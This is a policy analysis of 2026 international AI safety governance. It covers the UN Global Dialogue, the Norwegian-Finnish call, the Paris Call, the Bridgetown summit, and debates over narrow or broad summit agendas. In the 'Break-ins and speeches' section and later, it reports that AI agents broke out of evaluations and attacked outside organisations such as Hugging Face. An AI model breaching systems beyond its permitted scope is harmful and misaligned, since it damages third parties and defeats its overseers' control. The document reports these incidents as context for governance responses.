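At the UN, a resolution does much of what a host government does at an AI summit. In 2024, governments agreed to create a Global Dialogue on AI Governance as part of a UN agreement on technology, the Global Digital Compact. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on how the dialogue would work, and the Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Joint Nordic Statement* (2025) thanked them for this in February 2025. The General Assembly adopted the terms in resolution 79/325 in August 2025.

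*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) reports that the president of the General Assembly appointed two ambassadors, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, as co-chairs on 31 October 2025. Six months of consultations followed, and the co-chairs turned the terms into a programme. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside AI for Good, and the second will be in New York in May 2027.

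The United Nations (2026) announced safety as one of four themes for Geneva, under the heading "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI". The others were AI's opportunities and implications, the gaps between countries, and human rights. Safety had about the same share of the formal agenda as in Paris, where it was part of one of five workstreams.

The co-chairs found agreement in four areas. Three closely match the Dialogue's other themes, but none closely matches safety. Governments may have disagreed about safety, or the co-chairs may have put some of what they heard about it under cooperation.

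Setting the Dialogue's agenda by resolution has an advantage for anyone worried about severe risk. France could leave the Seoul thresholds out of its summit, but the United States can't remove safety from the Dialogue just because the next one is in New York. Using a resolution also makes it difficult for a few worried governments to give safety more space on the agenda, since the resolution includes other members' priorities too.

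The Dialogue also has little power to produce anything. Camelli and de Mooij of New York University describe it as a "non-negotiating format" where participants exchange experience and discuss evidence from a UN scientific panel. The UN gave it no new money from its regular budget, so it depends on voluntary contributions and existing staff.

Camelli and de Mooij wanted governments to use the first two Dialogues to develop a roadmap with six annexes. The first annex would be a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared risk categories and rules on what developers must disclose. They expected governments to negotiate the roadmap, but the Dialogues are meant to avoid negotiation, so governments would probably need to draft it somewhere else.

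The Dialogue's clearest advantage over the AI summits is its broader membership, although one popular figure exaggerates it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). But 90 countries had endorsed the New Delhi declaration earlier in the year, so only about 103 of the UN's 193 members had not. Guterres may have been using a narrower definition. Camelli and de Mooij similarly count 118 countries outside existing international initiatives on governing AI.

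### Break-ins and speeches

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems outside their tests. METR reported in August that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. About 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

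Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that 135 countries mentioned AI, "including its risks", when world leaders met at the UN General Assembly in New York in September. He counted close to 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. The share of UN members that raised the subject rose from about 26 per cent to 70 per cent in a year.

*Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026), an article from the UN's news service, describes the same 135 leaders as having brought up "concerns" over AI, which is a stronger claim than saying they mentioned it. The leaders who mentioned AI include a president who asked for help with computing power and Donald Trump, who told the Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls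 for stronger oversight of AI*).

Gill also had a reason to stress the increase, because he was helping to organise a summit on the basis of it. The count is good evidence that AI had become a normal subject in speeches by heads of government. Finding out how many leaders were worried about severe risk would require reading and classifying the speeches.

Leaders also discussed AI as a security problem that week. Yoshua Bengio and major AI companies were due to address the Security Council on 23 September. A week earlier, Guterres had named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and inequality, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

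### The Norwegian-Finnish call

On 21 September Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, published a short statement for other leaders to join. The original text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers directly to AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". The signatories make three requests:

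- **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help countries in every region to obtain expertise and trusted evaluation.
- **UN members** should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross "capability thresholds".

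The last request revives the idea of thresholds from Seoul for a new use, triggering a meeting of governments when one is crossed. Discussion of severe risk would then no longer depend on a host's choice of subjects. But the signatories did not define any thresholds, and the statement does not itself create an institution, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out.

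The request to companies also has a gap, because testing is mandatory only if somebody can punish a company for skipping it, and the signatories did not promise to pass laws. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has inspectors, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). In the text itself, however, the signatories ask governments only to "explore" creating the institution.

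The first 22 signatories represented the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Finland had two signatories, its president and its prime minister. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed.

The first signatories did not include the United States, China, Britain, France, South Korea, India or Switzerland. Of the six countries that have hosted an AI summit or plan to, only the United Arab Emirates signed in September. The call therefore let governments that had never controlled a summit agenda raise severe risk, but they did so without the United States and China, where companies build most frontier models.

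Some campaigners thought the leaders were asking for the wrong thing. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the German group AlgorithmWatch, argued that society was losing control over AI companies rather than over AI itself. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he warned that a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the American government could enforce existing laws now, including those against hacking. His objection is strongest for the break-ins, which prosecutors could investigate without a new institution, and weaker for a country such as Kenya, which has few ways to enforce its laws against a lab in California.

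### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 people, many of them by video, to discuss AI safety and security. They included the leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI also took part, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

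Macron warned of "real risks" to collective security 21 months after he hosted the summit that many safety researchers considered a failure. How a country hosts a summit is evidently a poor guide to what its government will want later, even under the same president.

The meeting on 9 November ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to loss of control. They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They also promised to strengthen early warnings about serious incidents and to consider a new mechanism for international cooperation.

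The Paris Call gives its signatories different duties. Developers are supposed to disclose their models' known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate them and have a way to interrupt a system. Governments plan to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. This division makes the Paris Call much more specific than the statement from Macron's 2025 summit.

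The French presidency claimed that the Paris text was the first to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response to frontier risks. This claim needs some qualification, since companies had already made detailed safety promises in a text of their own in Seoul. Governments and companies both signed the Paris text.

The Seoul promises had a deadline, but according to Libnanews (2026), the French announcement gave no timetable for the new commitments and no penalties for breaking them. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he had nothing against the content but that it would never work without regulators to follow up.

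The first list of signatories contained six states, ten companies and four civil society organisations, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026). The states were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, all of which except France had already signed the Norwegian-Finnish call.

The number of companies that signed also makes the declaration's support look stronger than it was. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but so did Synthesia, which makes video presenters, Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, and Hugging Face, the target of the July attack. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. Google and Meta had both signed the Seoul commitments.

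AI Safety Connect and SaferAI were two of the four civil society signatories. SaferAI had presented its cyber-risk estimates at AI Safety Connect's New Delhi event. The two groups, which in February had to invite officials to their own meetings, were listed alongside six governments in November. The listing shows that they had access to the process, but not that either group wrote or changed any of the text.

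Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting but are not on the first list of signatories, although Global News includes Japan among the early supporters. Bessent's presence shows that the Trump administration was willing to listen to a discussion on safety, even after the president's speech in New York. No EU representative was on the French list of participants, which led dpa-AFX to ask in *KI-Risiken* whether Macron was bypassing the EU.

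By 20 November, 17 states and 10 developers had endorsed the Paris Call. Three days later, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The number of countries had roughly tripled in two weeks, but almost no new companies had joined.

### The Bridgetown summit

The third initiative was the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, a UN summit that Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted in person and online on 23 November. Gill said Barbados was a good place to broaden a debate that often included only the countries building the most advanced systems.

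The meeting opened with leaders' messages, followed by two roundtables. One was about managing risk and covered model evaluation, lessons from incidents, preparedness and national capacity. The other was about access to AI, inclusion and the representation of languages and cultures.

They left military uses of AI off the agenda and planned no negotiated text, which made it easier for governments to attend. Countries that disagree about autonomous weapons could still discuss testing, and delegates did not have to clear a declaration with their capitals. The drawback is that governments did not have to agree to anything.

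The UN expected ministers from Norway and Finland, heads of AI safety institutes, company executives and members of its scientific panel. It also expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts, so people from both leading AI powers would at least hear the discussion. The size of the meeting is uncertain. Global Issues reported a forecast of about 150 participants, while Berliner Zeitung, citing advance information from the UN, reported more than 250.

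At the end, Guterres called on governments to start discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He wanted it to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models and support for countries that could not do this alone. He also wanted governments to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Gill had described the framework beforehand as something countries could use to build their own safety systems, not a treaty or regulation.

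The three initiatives differ as follows:

| | Norwegian-Finnish call | Paris Call | Bridgetown summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 23 November 2026 |
| Organisers | Norway and Finland | France | Barbados and the UN |
| First signatories | 20 countries and the European Commission | 6 countries, 10 companies, 4 civil society groups | No list of supporting governments |
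| Later count | 32 countries and the Commission (20 November) | 17 countries and 10 developers (20 November); 18 leaders and 11 AI leaders (23 November) | – |
| Main proposal | Testing, shared standards and a possible international institution | Common evaluation, incident warnings and duties for developers | A risk framework within a year, and investment in poorer countries' capacity |
| United States and China | Neither signed at launch | US treasury secretary took part; neither signed at launch | UN expected a US diplomat and Chinese experts; no evidence of commitments |

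Mottley made the most concrete demands of the day. She agreed that an AI laboratory should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. She also wanted governments to have a "kill switch" to cut off their country's access to a model in an emergency, and thought this should be a condition of sale.

A small country can't make a developer shut down a model everywhere, but it might be able to insist on a shutdown clause in its own contracts. Macron similarly argued in his video message that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before entering a market. Countries with large markets could use the threat of exclusion far more effectively than Barbados can.

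### Whether a safety meeting stays on safety

Half of the roundtables at the Bridgetown summit were about access and inclusion, although the summit's title included the word "safety". The hosts' closing text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed that countries in the same region share pools of the specialised chips that AI systems need. These subjects would also have suited the New Delhi summit.

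The UN intended some of this breadth from the start. Gill told Goldberg that risks from frontier models were important, but that harm could arise wherever people used AI without adequate safeguards or an understanding of local conditions. The day before the summit, the UN's scientific panel published a brief on building AI capacity. Its main point was that countries could adapt existing models or build smaller ones for particular tasks, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The panel still wanted effective guardrails for frontier models before and during their use.

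Part of the second roundtable is relevant to severe risk. A government that can't test a model has to trust the developer, including on whether its safeguards work in local languages. Gill also said that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, compared with six in low-income countries. An AI-aided cyberattack would be much harder to contain in a country without such a team.

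Shared chips are less directly connected to safety. A regional pool might help researchers test models, but companies and universities could use the same chips for farming or translation, which is why many governments want them. So how much capacity-building counts as safety work depends on what the money buys. Berliner Zeitung reported that Guterres wanted about $3 billion in initial pledges for a capacity fund and that the closing text named no donors.

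Participants also remembered different things. For Finland's transport and communications ministry, the main message was that AI should be human-centred and well governed, with more attention to sharing its benefits evenly. Its minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the Norwegian-Finnish call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Both descriptions can be accurate, but the ministry's main message gives little hint that AI break-ins had prompted the meeting.

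Even the ban on military subjects did not hold completely. The organisers could keep them out of the roundtables, but Guterres, one of the two hosts, repeated that machines choosing whom to kill were "absolutely unacceptable" and that governments should prohibit autonomous weapons.

A safety meeting can stay narrow if its organisers don't need everyone to agree. Macron's meeting was small, and its text dealt mainly with evaluation, incidents and responsibility. The UN has to address countries with no frontier developers, whose governments reasonably ask what they would gain from discussing other countries' companies. Putting access on the agenda gave them a reason to come but left less time for severe risk. Even so, the first roundtable alone gave risk management half of the discussion programme, far more than it had in New Delhi.

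### Where the proposals go in 2027

A one-year deadline for the framework would fall in late November 2027. Gill named three meetings where governments could work on it: the second Global Dialogue in May, the Geneva summit in June and the G20 summit in Manchester in December. The G20 includes the United States, China and India as well as the main European economies, so Britain will host the leading AI powers that were missing from the autumn's calls.

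Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has said he will put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency, according to Libnanews. He offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute and wanted progress on international standards. But he also stressed that AI could help treat cancer and dementia, so the G20 agenda may be as broad as those of the later AI summits. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer technical exchanges after the Paris meeting while insisting that countries could monitor models in different ways.

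The Manchester summit comes after Guterres's deadline, so leaders there could approve a finished framework but would be late to start one. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and his successor will have to decide whether to spend time on a proposal that governments have not yet adopted.

### Incidents or advocacy

The break-ins are the most obvious explanation for the renewed attention to severe risk. The Norwegian-Finnish signatories mention them in their statement, and Gill named them first when Goldberg asked why the UN had called the Bridgetown summit. The timing also fits. The Global Call for AI Red Lines began at the General Assembly in September 2025, and Gill counted close to 50 mentions of AI that year. The 2026 speeches followed both a year of campaigning and the break-ins.

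Warnings from inside the industry were another cause. Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that he and Stubb had acted in response to concerns from people at AI companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had recently warned of severe consequences if development did not slow down. These warnings are hard to separate from the incidents because the companies were partly reacting to what their own systems had done.

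Neither explanation accounts for everything. The Paris meeting continued talks that political leaders and AI executives had held at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Some leaders were already discussing AI with the companies, though we don't know from this how much of the June conversation was about severe risk. The July Dialogue had also involved many governments in discussing AI, and AI's growing economic importance would have increased the number of mentions even without the break-in.

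Advocates and researchers probably influenced the content of the autumn texts more than their timing. Governments had discussed independent testing at Bletchley and thresholds in Seoul. Camelli and de Mooij proposed a common evaluation framework in January 2026, in a paper funded by the Norwegian government. Norway's prime minister asked for common standards eight months later. When the incidents made ministers want to respond, they could choose from existing proposals.

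By then, some of the people who had worked on those proposals also had influential roles. Bengio and Maria Ressa, who had announced the red-lines campaign, co-chair the UN's scientific panel. METR, whose staff had long worked on dangerous capabilities, investigated the Hugging Face attack. Without such people, governments might have treated the break-ins as ordinary cybersecurity failures.

The evidence for this division between timing and content is mostly circumstantial. Drafts of the Norwegian-Finnish call would show whether it began as a response to the incidents or as an older plan for an international institution, with the incidents added later. The General Assembly speeches are public, so researchers could check how many of the 135 leaders mentioned a break-in, how many repeated a campaign's language and how many mainly wanted access to AI.

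## Arguments and designs for narrow and broad agendas

France and the UN could each hold a meeting about safety in late 2026 because each called its own. At the AI summits, the subject depends on the host. Some people who follow the series want the summits to concentrate on frontier AI again, while others think that agenda was too narrow from the start.

### The case for a narrow agenda

Lucia Velasco makes the fullest argument for a narrow agenda in *The AI Summit Series*, published before the Paris summit by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. She begins by noting that leaders and executives already can't attend all of the G7, the G20, the World Economic Forum and the AI events run by UNESCO, the OECD and the ITU. None of these focuses on frontier AI, and many give companies only a small role. She thinks the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul could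 not have come out of the G7 or the G20.

Velasco thinks a broad agenda also causes problems within each summit. A president or chief executive can't follow five workstreams closely, so they will either give each a little attention or neglect some. After the summit, a new host with a small budget will struggle to continue everything the last host started, and promises on different subjects will pile up until they are hard to track. Velasco accepts that broad summits give some important issues more attention and help people see how they are connected, but she thinks the problems outweigh these benefits.

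In Transformer's preview of the New Delhi summit, Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect said a good consultant would have told India to push one or two of its seven working groups. Velasco, whom Transformer also interviewed, doubted that an AI superpower would discuss national security with a country far behind it in AI. She thought it would make no sense to tell every government about a new model that had shown signs of going rogue.

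The events of autumn 2026 partly support her. Kenya and South Africa signed a statement about AI systems breaking into computers, so interest in the subject extends well beyond the countries that build frontier models. But the United States and China, the two governments she had in mind, did not sign it.

The claim that focus produced the early results is harder to assess. Bletchley and Seoul led to a declaration on severe risk, company commitments and a scientific report, and the later summits produced nothing comparable. However, Seoul's hosts had already added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, and ministers there still agreed on the most specific text of the series. The host, the American government and the number of guests all changed between Seoul and Paris, along with the agenda. Two focused summits and two broad ones are too few to separate these causes. Seoul suggests that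 a summit can cover other subjects without achieving much less on safety, provided the host still wants results there.

### The case for a broad agenda

Supporters of a broad agenda object first to the choice of risks. Deshmukh and colleagues argue that the formal promises from Bletchley and Seoul cover a narrow set of future risks and include much less about the harms AI is already causing, such as those to workers, competition and children online. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, made a related point to Goldberg about harm from systems much less advanced than those at the frontier.

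They also object to who sets the agenda. Abhishek Singh, one of the organisers of the New Delhi summit, told Transformer that one of its goals was to widen access to computing power, data and algorithms, especially for the Global South. Few governments there have a frontier developer to regulate, but all must decide whether to buy AI systems and what to do when those systems fail. Alanoca and Okolo credit India with a less Western-centred agenda, focused on what "middle powers" could do together.

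Some people who work on safety accept much of this. Before the New Delhi summit, Niki Iliadis of The Future Society told Transformer that the field's failure to bring in the Global South was a flaw. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, told Transformer that mainstream discussions of safety had not included enough of the region's expertise. At the summit, Adams and her partners launched a research network to change this.

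When Transformer pressed Singh on the agenda's lack of focus, he replied that it was "quite wide and comprehensive". His better argument was that the worst had not happened since Bletchley. That was fair in February 2026, but the break-ins that summer made it a much weaker reason for putting frontier AI lower on the agenda.

A broad summit might also keep the series going. An unnamed governance expert told Transformer that the main thing was to have another summit to look forward to, because governments would be grateful for an existing forum if something went badly wrong in, say, 2029. Something did go wrong within months, and governments held new meetings instead of waiting for the next AI summit. The series seems less necessary in an emergency than the expert expected, although contacts from earlier summits may have made the new meetings easier to arrange.

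### Companies and the broad summits

Several critics of the narrow agenda are just as critical of the broad summits that followed. Deshmukh and colleagues argue that governments in the Global South are offering their populations to AI companies as customers and sources of data. They fear that talk of "democratising" AI will lead to more people using the same few companies' products. Singh's stated goals give this fear some support, since they also included presenting India as a provider of AI services to the world.

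Their main precedent is India's digital payments system. The government promoted it as public infrastructure and an alternative to large technology companies, but two apps now dominate it, Google Pay and PhonePe, which belongs to the American retailer Walmart. The same could happen if a summit funds shared AI tools without addressing who owns the models and data centres they depend on.

Alanoca and Okolo think companies have also taken over the vocabulary. They report the journalist Karen Hao's warning in New Delhi that companies were redefining words such as "sovereignty" and "regulation". A government might call its AI sovereign while running it on a foreign company's closed model, which it can't inspect. Alanoca and Okolo regard New Delhi as a continuation of Paris because both summits moved from governance towards promoting national companies.

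This criticism is about who has power at a summit, so changing the number of subjects on the agenda would not answer it. Companies were prominent at Bletchley too, and Deshmukh and colleagues note that the second day of the summits has consistently been for closed talks between governments and industry. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) points out that the New Delhi declaration sets out principles without any means of holding anyone to them, which is another problem that a broad or narrow summit could have.

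### How each side can reply

People who want a narrow agenda can reply that governments can already discuss other subjects elsewhere. A country left out of talks on frontier AI can still raise jobs, languages and access to chips at the UN, where it has the same vote as the United States. If the AI summits drop frontier AI, governments will have no equally established place to discuss it with the companies that build it.

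That was truer when Velasco wrote her post than it is now. Governments and developers have signed the Paris Call of November 2026, which deals mainly with frontier AI. But it has no fixed schedule of meetings, and the American and Chinese governments had not signed it when it launched.

The best reply from supporters of a broad agenda uses Velasco's own point about companies. Deshmukh and colleagues observe that the heads of technology companies come to the AI summits but ignore other international forums. If governments send child safety or workers' rights to the UN, they will discuss these subjects without the people who run the companies. A minister who wants to question a chief executive about chatbots and children therefore has a good reason to want the subject on the summit agenda.

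Both sides therefore want time with senior people from governments and companies, which is scarce. A longer programme can't add much of it. India scheduled hundreds of sessions but had only one day with most of the leaders and chief executives. The Oxford memo that Velasco led proposes a way to divide that time.

### The Oxford Martin design

Velasco and colleagues published their memo on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. One of its main authors, Henry de Zoete, had led the British preparations for Bletchley as Rishi Sunak's adviser on AI. The 30 authors include several Chinese researchers and two people from Google DeepMind. None of the 30 is listed with an institution in India, Africa or Latin America, which may help explain some of the memo's choices. The authors did not all agree with every recommendation.

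Velasco and colleagues compare four ways to set the agenda.

The first design is the present system, in which the host sets the agenda. This gives the host a strong reason to make the summit succeed, but subjects change from year to year and unfinished work can be dropped. The second design is to run parallel workstreams, as France did. Specialist groups can then continue their work even if the main summit turns to something else, but they are expensive to run and may not talk to one another.

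The third is coordinated succession, which copies how three successive holders of the EU's rotating presidency plan together. Three hosts would agree on a shared framework, and each would choose its own priorities within it. However, the largest of the three might dominate, and each host would have less room to react to new developments. Three yearly summits would also need a longer plan than the EU's, which covers 18 months because each presidency lasts six.

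The fourth is an international steering committee that sets long-term priorities. The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative now hosted by the OECD, has used one. Velasco and colleagues warn that such a committee can be ineffective if its members from outside government have no real influence.

They recommend combining the third and fourth. Successive hosts would work together as a troika, and a committee of leading AI countries would keep a multiyear roadmap, which experts would help update. A small permanent team would keep records and support each host, which would appoint the rest of the staff.

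The annual summit would have two tracks. In Track 1, a core group of countries and the main AI companies would discuss how to govern frontier AI. The companies might be members or only observers. In Track 2, many more countries would discuss how advanced AI could serve the public. Between summits, ministers and technical experts from the core group would hold a meeting to check progress on earlier promises, discuss new scientific findings and prepare for the next summit.

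The design would change who makes most of the important decisions:

| Decision | Oxford Martin design | Practice so far |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of host | Track 1 countries vote on bids from their own members, two years ahead and with rotation between regions | No formal procedure; the current host has a say |
| Agenda on frontier AI | Committee of Track 1 countries | Host |
| Agenda on public benefits | Host | Host |
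| Who attends talks on frontier AI | Track 1 members, chosen by criteria such as AI capability and regulation | Host |
| Who attends the wider talks | Host, the committee or both | Host |
| What the summit produces | Host has the final say | Host, after negotiations |

Under the arrangement in the last row, the host could leave thresholds for dangerous capabilities out of the summit's results even if the committee had put them on the agenda. Velasco and colleagues recommend concentrating any political declaration on Track 1, but their rules would let a host ignore this recommendation.

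The memo and Velasco's earlier post also differ on who should take part. In the post, she wanted companies and civil society at the summits and suggested equal representation for different groups on planning committees. In the memo, companies are the only outsiders with a proposed place in Track 1. Campaigners and independent researchers could advise on the roadmap, but most would be limited to Track 2.

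### New Delhi with two tracks

The memo came out a year before the New Delhi summit, so assigning that summit's events to the two tracks takes some guesswork. A plausible division would be:

| Part of the New Delhi summit | Likely track | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and Trusted AI working group: testing frontier models, global governance framework | 1 | Brazil, one of the two co-chairs, would lose its place |
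| The same group's tools for reducing bias | 2 | Little |
| The other six working groups | 2 | Little; India would still decide |
| Panel on AI safety, 20 February | 1 | The Singaporean minister and the head of the British institute could stay, but the public probably could not |
| AI Safety Connect session, 20 February | 1 | Malaysia's minister would lose his place |
| Ada Lovelace Institute's panel on red lines | 1, by subject | The organiser would have no seat |
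| Leaders' plenary and chief executives' roundtable | 2, for talks on investment and supply chains | Leaders would need a separate session on frontier AI |
| Companies' promise to share data on how people use AI | 2 | Little |
| Companies' promise to test in more languages | Both | Tests of safeguards in Track 1, tests of usefulness in Track 2 |

Velasco and colleagues suggest 16 possible members for Track 1: Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. This group would exclude 13 of the 28 countries that took part at Bletchley, including Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia, and 75 of the 90 countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

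The list includes no African or Latin American country, although Kenya belongs to the network of AI safety institutes. It also omits Norway and Finland, which later led the call for control of frontier models. Only three of the six countries that first signed the Paris Call would qualify. A list based mainly on AI capability therefore leaves out some of the governments that have been most willing to act on severe risk. The memo allows for regular reviews of the membership, and a simple improvement would be to add willingness to take on commitments as a criterion.

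India would have kept most of its summit: the exhibition, the investment announcements, and the working groups on development, skills and science. It would also have had a seat on the committee deciding the agenda on frontier AI, but as one of 16 members, and it could not have chosen which countries joined those talks.

The political loss would have been greater. India presented the summit as one for the Global South, so it would have had to explain to African and Latin American presidents why they could not attend the part with the most powerful governments and companies. If negotiators had concentrated on a Track 1 declaration, the text with 90 endorsements would also have become less important than that declaration.

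The main benefit would have been continuity, since a roadmap could have kept the unfinished Seoul thresholds on the agenda, with an interim meeting in 2025 to prepare proposals. India might also have gained prestige by bringing American and Chinese officials together to discuss the most capable systems, which the British and Korean hosts did not manage at leaders' level.

### Whether hosts would accept limits

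Velasco and colleagues recognise that formal rules require governments to give up some independence, and that a host may care less about a summit it can't shape. They propose giving hosts Track 2 and the final say over results. This may be enough for a host that doesn't mind discussing frontier AI but has other priorities. It would do little to stop a host that wants to avoid the subject from scheduling a short Track 1 meeting and putting its effort elsewhere.

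The best time to get a promise from a host country is before it is chosen. Switzerland, for example, sought the 2027 summit and might well have agreed to reserve time for frontier AI if the governments choosing the host had asked. A vote by Track 1 countries would give them a chance to ask. The vote would be less useful when few countries wanted to host. Also, once preparations were under way, nobody could easily take the summit away from a host that broke its promise.

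Two summits have already had joint hosts. In Seoul, South Korea broadened the agenda while the UK, as co-host, helped keep the safety work going. India co-hosted the Paris summit with France, but neither government made severe risk a priority there. Velasco and colleagues list joint hosting as an option but warn of deadlock if the hosts disagree. The Seoul hosts avoided deadlock, perhaps because both governments wanted results on safety.

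Limits on hosts could also backfire. The American government, which reportedly insisted on leaving existential risk out of the Paris statement, would sit on the Track 1 committee. If the committee needed everyone's agreement, one member could keep severe risk off the only track meant for it. Under the present system, a willing host can go ahead without the United States, much as Emmanuel Macron did with the Paris Call.

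### Whether leaders would ignore the safety track

A separate track is useful only if people with authority attend it. In Paris, the workstream on trust and the network of safety institutes both continued their work, but the closing statement had almost nothing on severe risk. A Track 1 made up of officials could have equally little effect on the closing statement while leaders announce investments elsewhere at the summit. Velasco and colleagues want clearer expectations about who attends, and point to the G20 and the Asia-Pacific group APEC, where heads of government are expected to come.

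The separate meetings of 2026 offer rough evidence that a safety track can attract important guests, but that the two most important governments may attend and still promise nothing. Senior officials and company heads came to Macron's meeting. The results at Bridgetown were less clear. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing, and mentions an article by Gill and Renata Dwan noting that neither country had backed earlier central safety initiatives.

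Countries without a seat could also ignore what Track 1 decided. The Swiss Green politician Gerhard Andrey, in Inside IT's *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, wants Geneva to do for AI what Basel has done for large banks. Central banks from a small group of mostly wealthy countries set up the Basel committee on banking supervision, and many countries outside it later adopted its standards, which helped their banks do business abroad. Track 1 would need to offer outsiders a similar incentive, such as the results of safety tests they could not run themselves.

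### A broad alternative

Some groups that want a broad agenda have their own proposals for improving the summits. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) describes an online workshop that the alliance organised in May 2026 with an Indian law university and BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. More than 65 people took part. They wanted the Geneva summit to centre on human rights and to treat biometric surveillance, the taking of data without consent and the energy use of data centres as risks alongside those from frontier AI.

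Participants wanted civil society to help choose the subjects and the Swiss government to explain how it used their suggestions. They also asked for travel funding and visa help, without which a small organisation in Nairobi would struggle to attend a summit in Geneva, even if invitations were open. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) similarly recommends preparing for the summit through workstreams in several languages, with more people from the Global South.

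Their most practical proposal is a public register of promises, with a named owner and deadline for each, reviews between summits and some independent monitoring. People on both sides of the dispute could support this, because it would have shown that nobody finished the Seoul thresholds and would also show if a promise on African languages went unmet. It would also constrain a host less than the Oxford Martin design, because the host could still choose its own agenda. But a register could do no more than embarrass governments that break promises, so it would not have put thresholds on the Paris programme.

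### What Geneva has adopted

Switzerland has adopted some of the continuity that Velasco and colleagues wanted, but not the two tracks. It has invited representatives of all previous hosts. The United Arab Emirates will co-chair the Geneva summit before hosting its own in 2028, according to SceneNow's *UAE to Co-Chair 2027 AI Summit With Switzerland & Host 2028 Edition*. Guy Parmelin, the Swiss president, more cautiously called the Emirates a partner. Earlier summits had similar links. The UK, the previous host, co-hosted the Seoul summit, and India, the next host, co-hosted the Paris one. For a full troika in Geneva, India would also need a formal role.

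The United Arab Emirates also learned about two years ahead that it would host, as the memo recommends, while Switzerland had 16 months. India's choice of Geneva did not follow the proposed procedure, under which Switzerland could not have bid without first joining Track 1. This is odd, because Velasco and colleagues also wanted neutral venues acceptable to both the United States and China.

No multi-year roadmap exists, and the closest thing is the plan for governments to develop the Geneva declaration further in the Emirates. BAKOM told the May workshop that it was considering how to make the series more permanent without duplicating the UN's work, and that Japan was also interested in hosting a later summit. Unlike interim meetings of a core group, the "Road to Geneva" events are open to governments, companies, researchers and campaigners.

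The two Swiss priorities, prosperity and trustworthy use, only slightly resemble the two tracks, because the second priority covers all kinds of AI and the government has announced no separate membership for either. A closed Track 1 is also hard to reconcile with Parmelin's view, reported in BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*, that smaller countries should organise so that a few major powers do not control the governance of AI.

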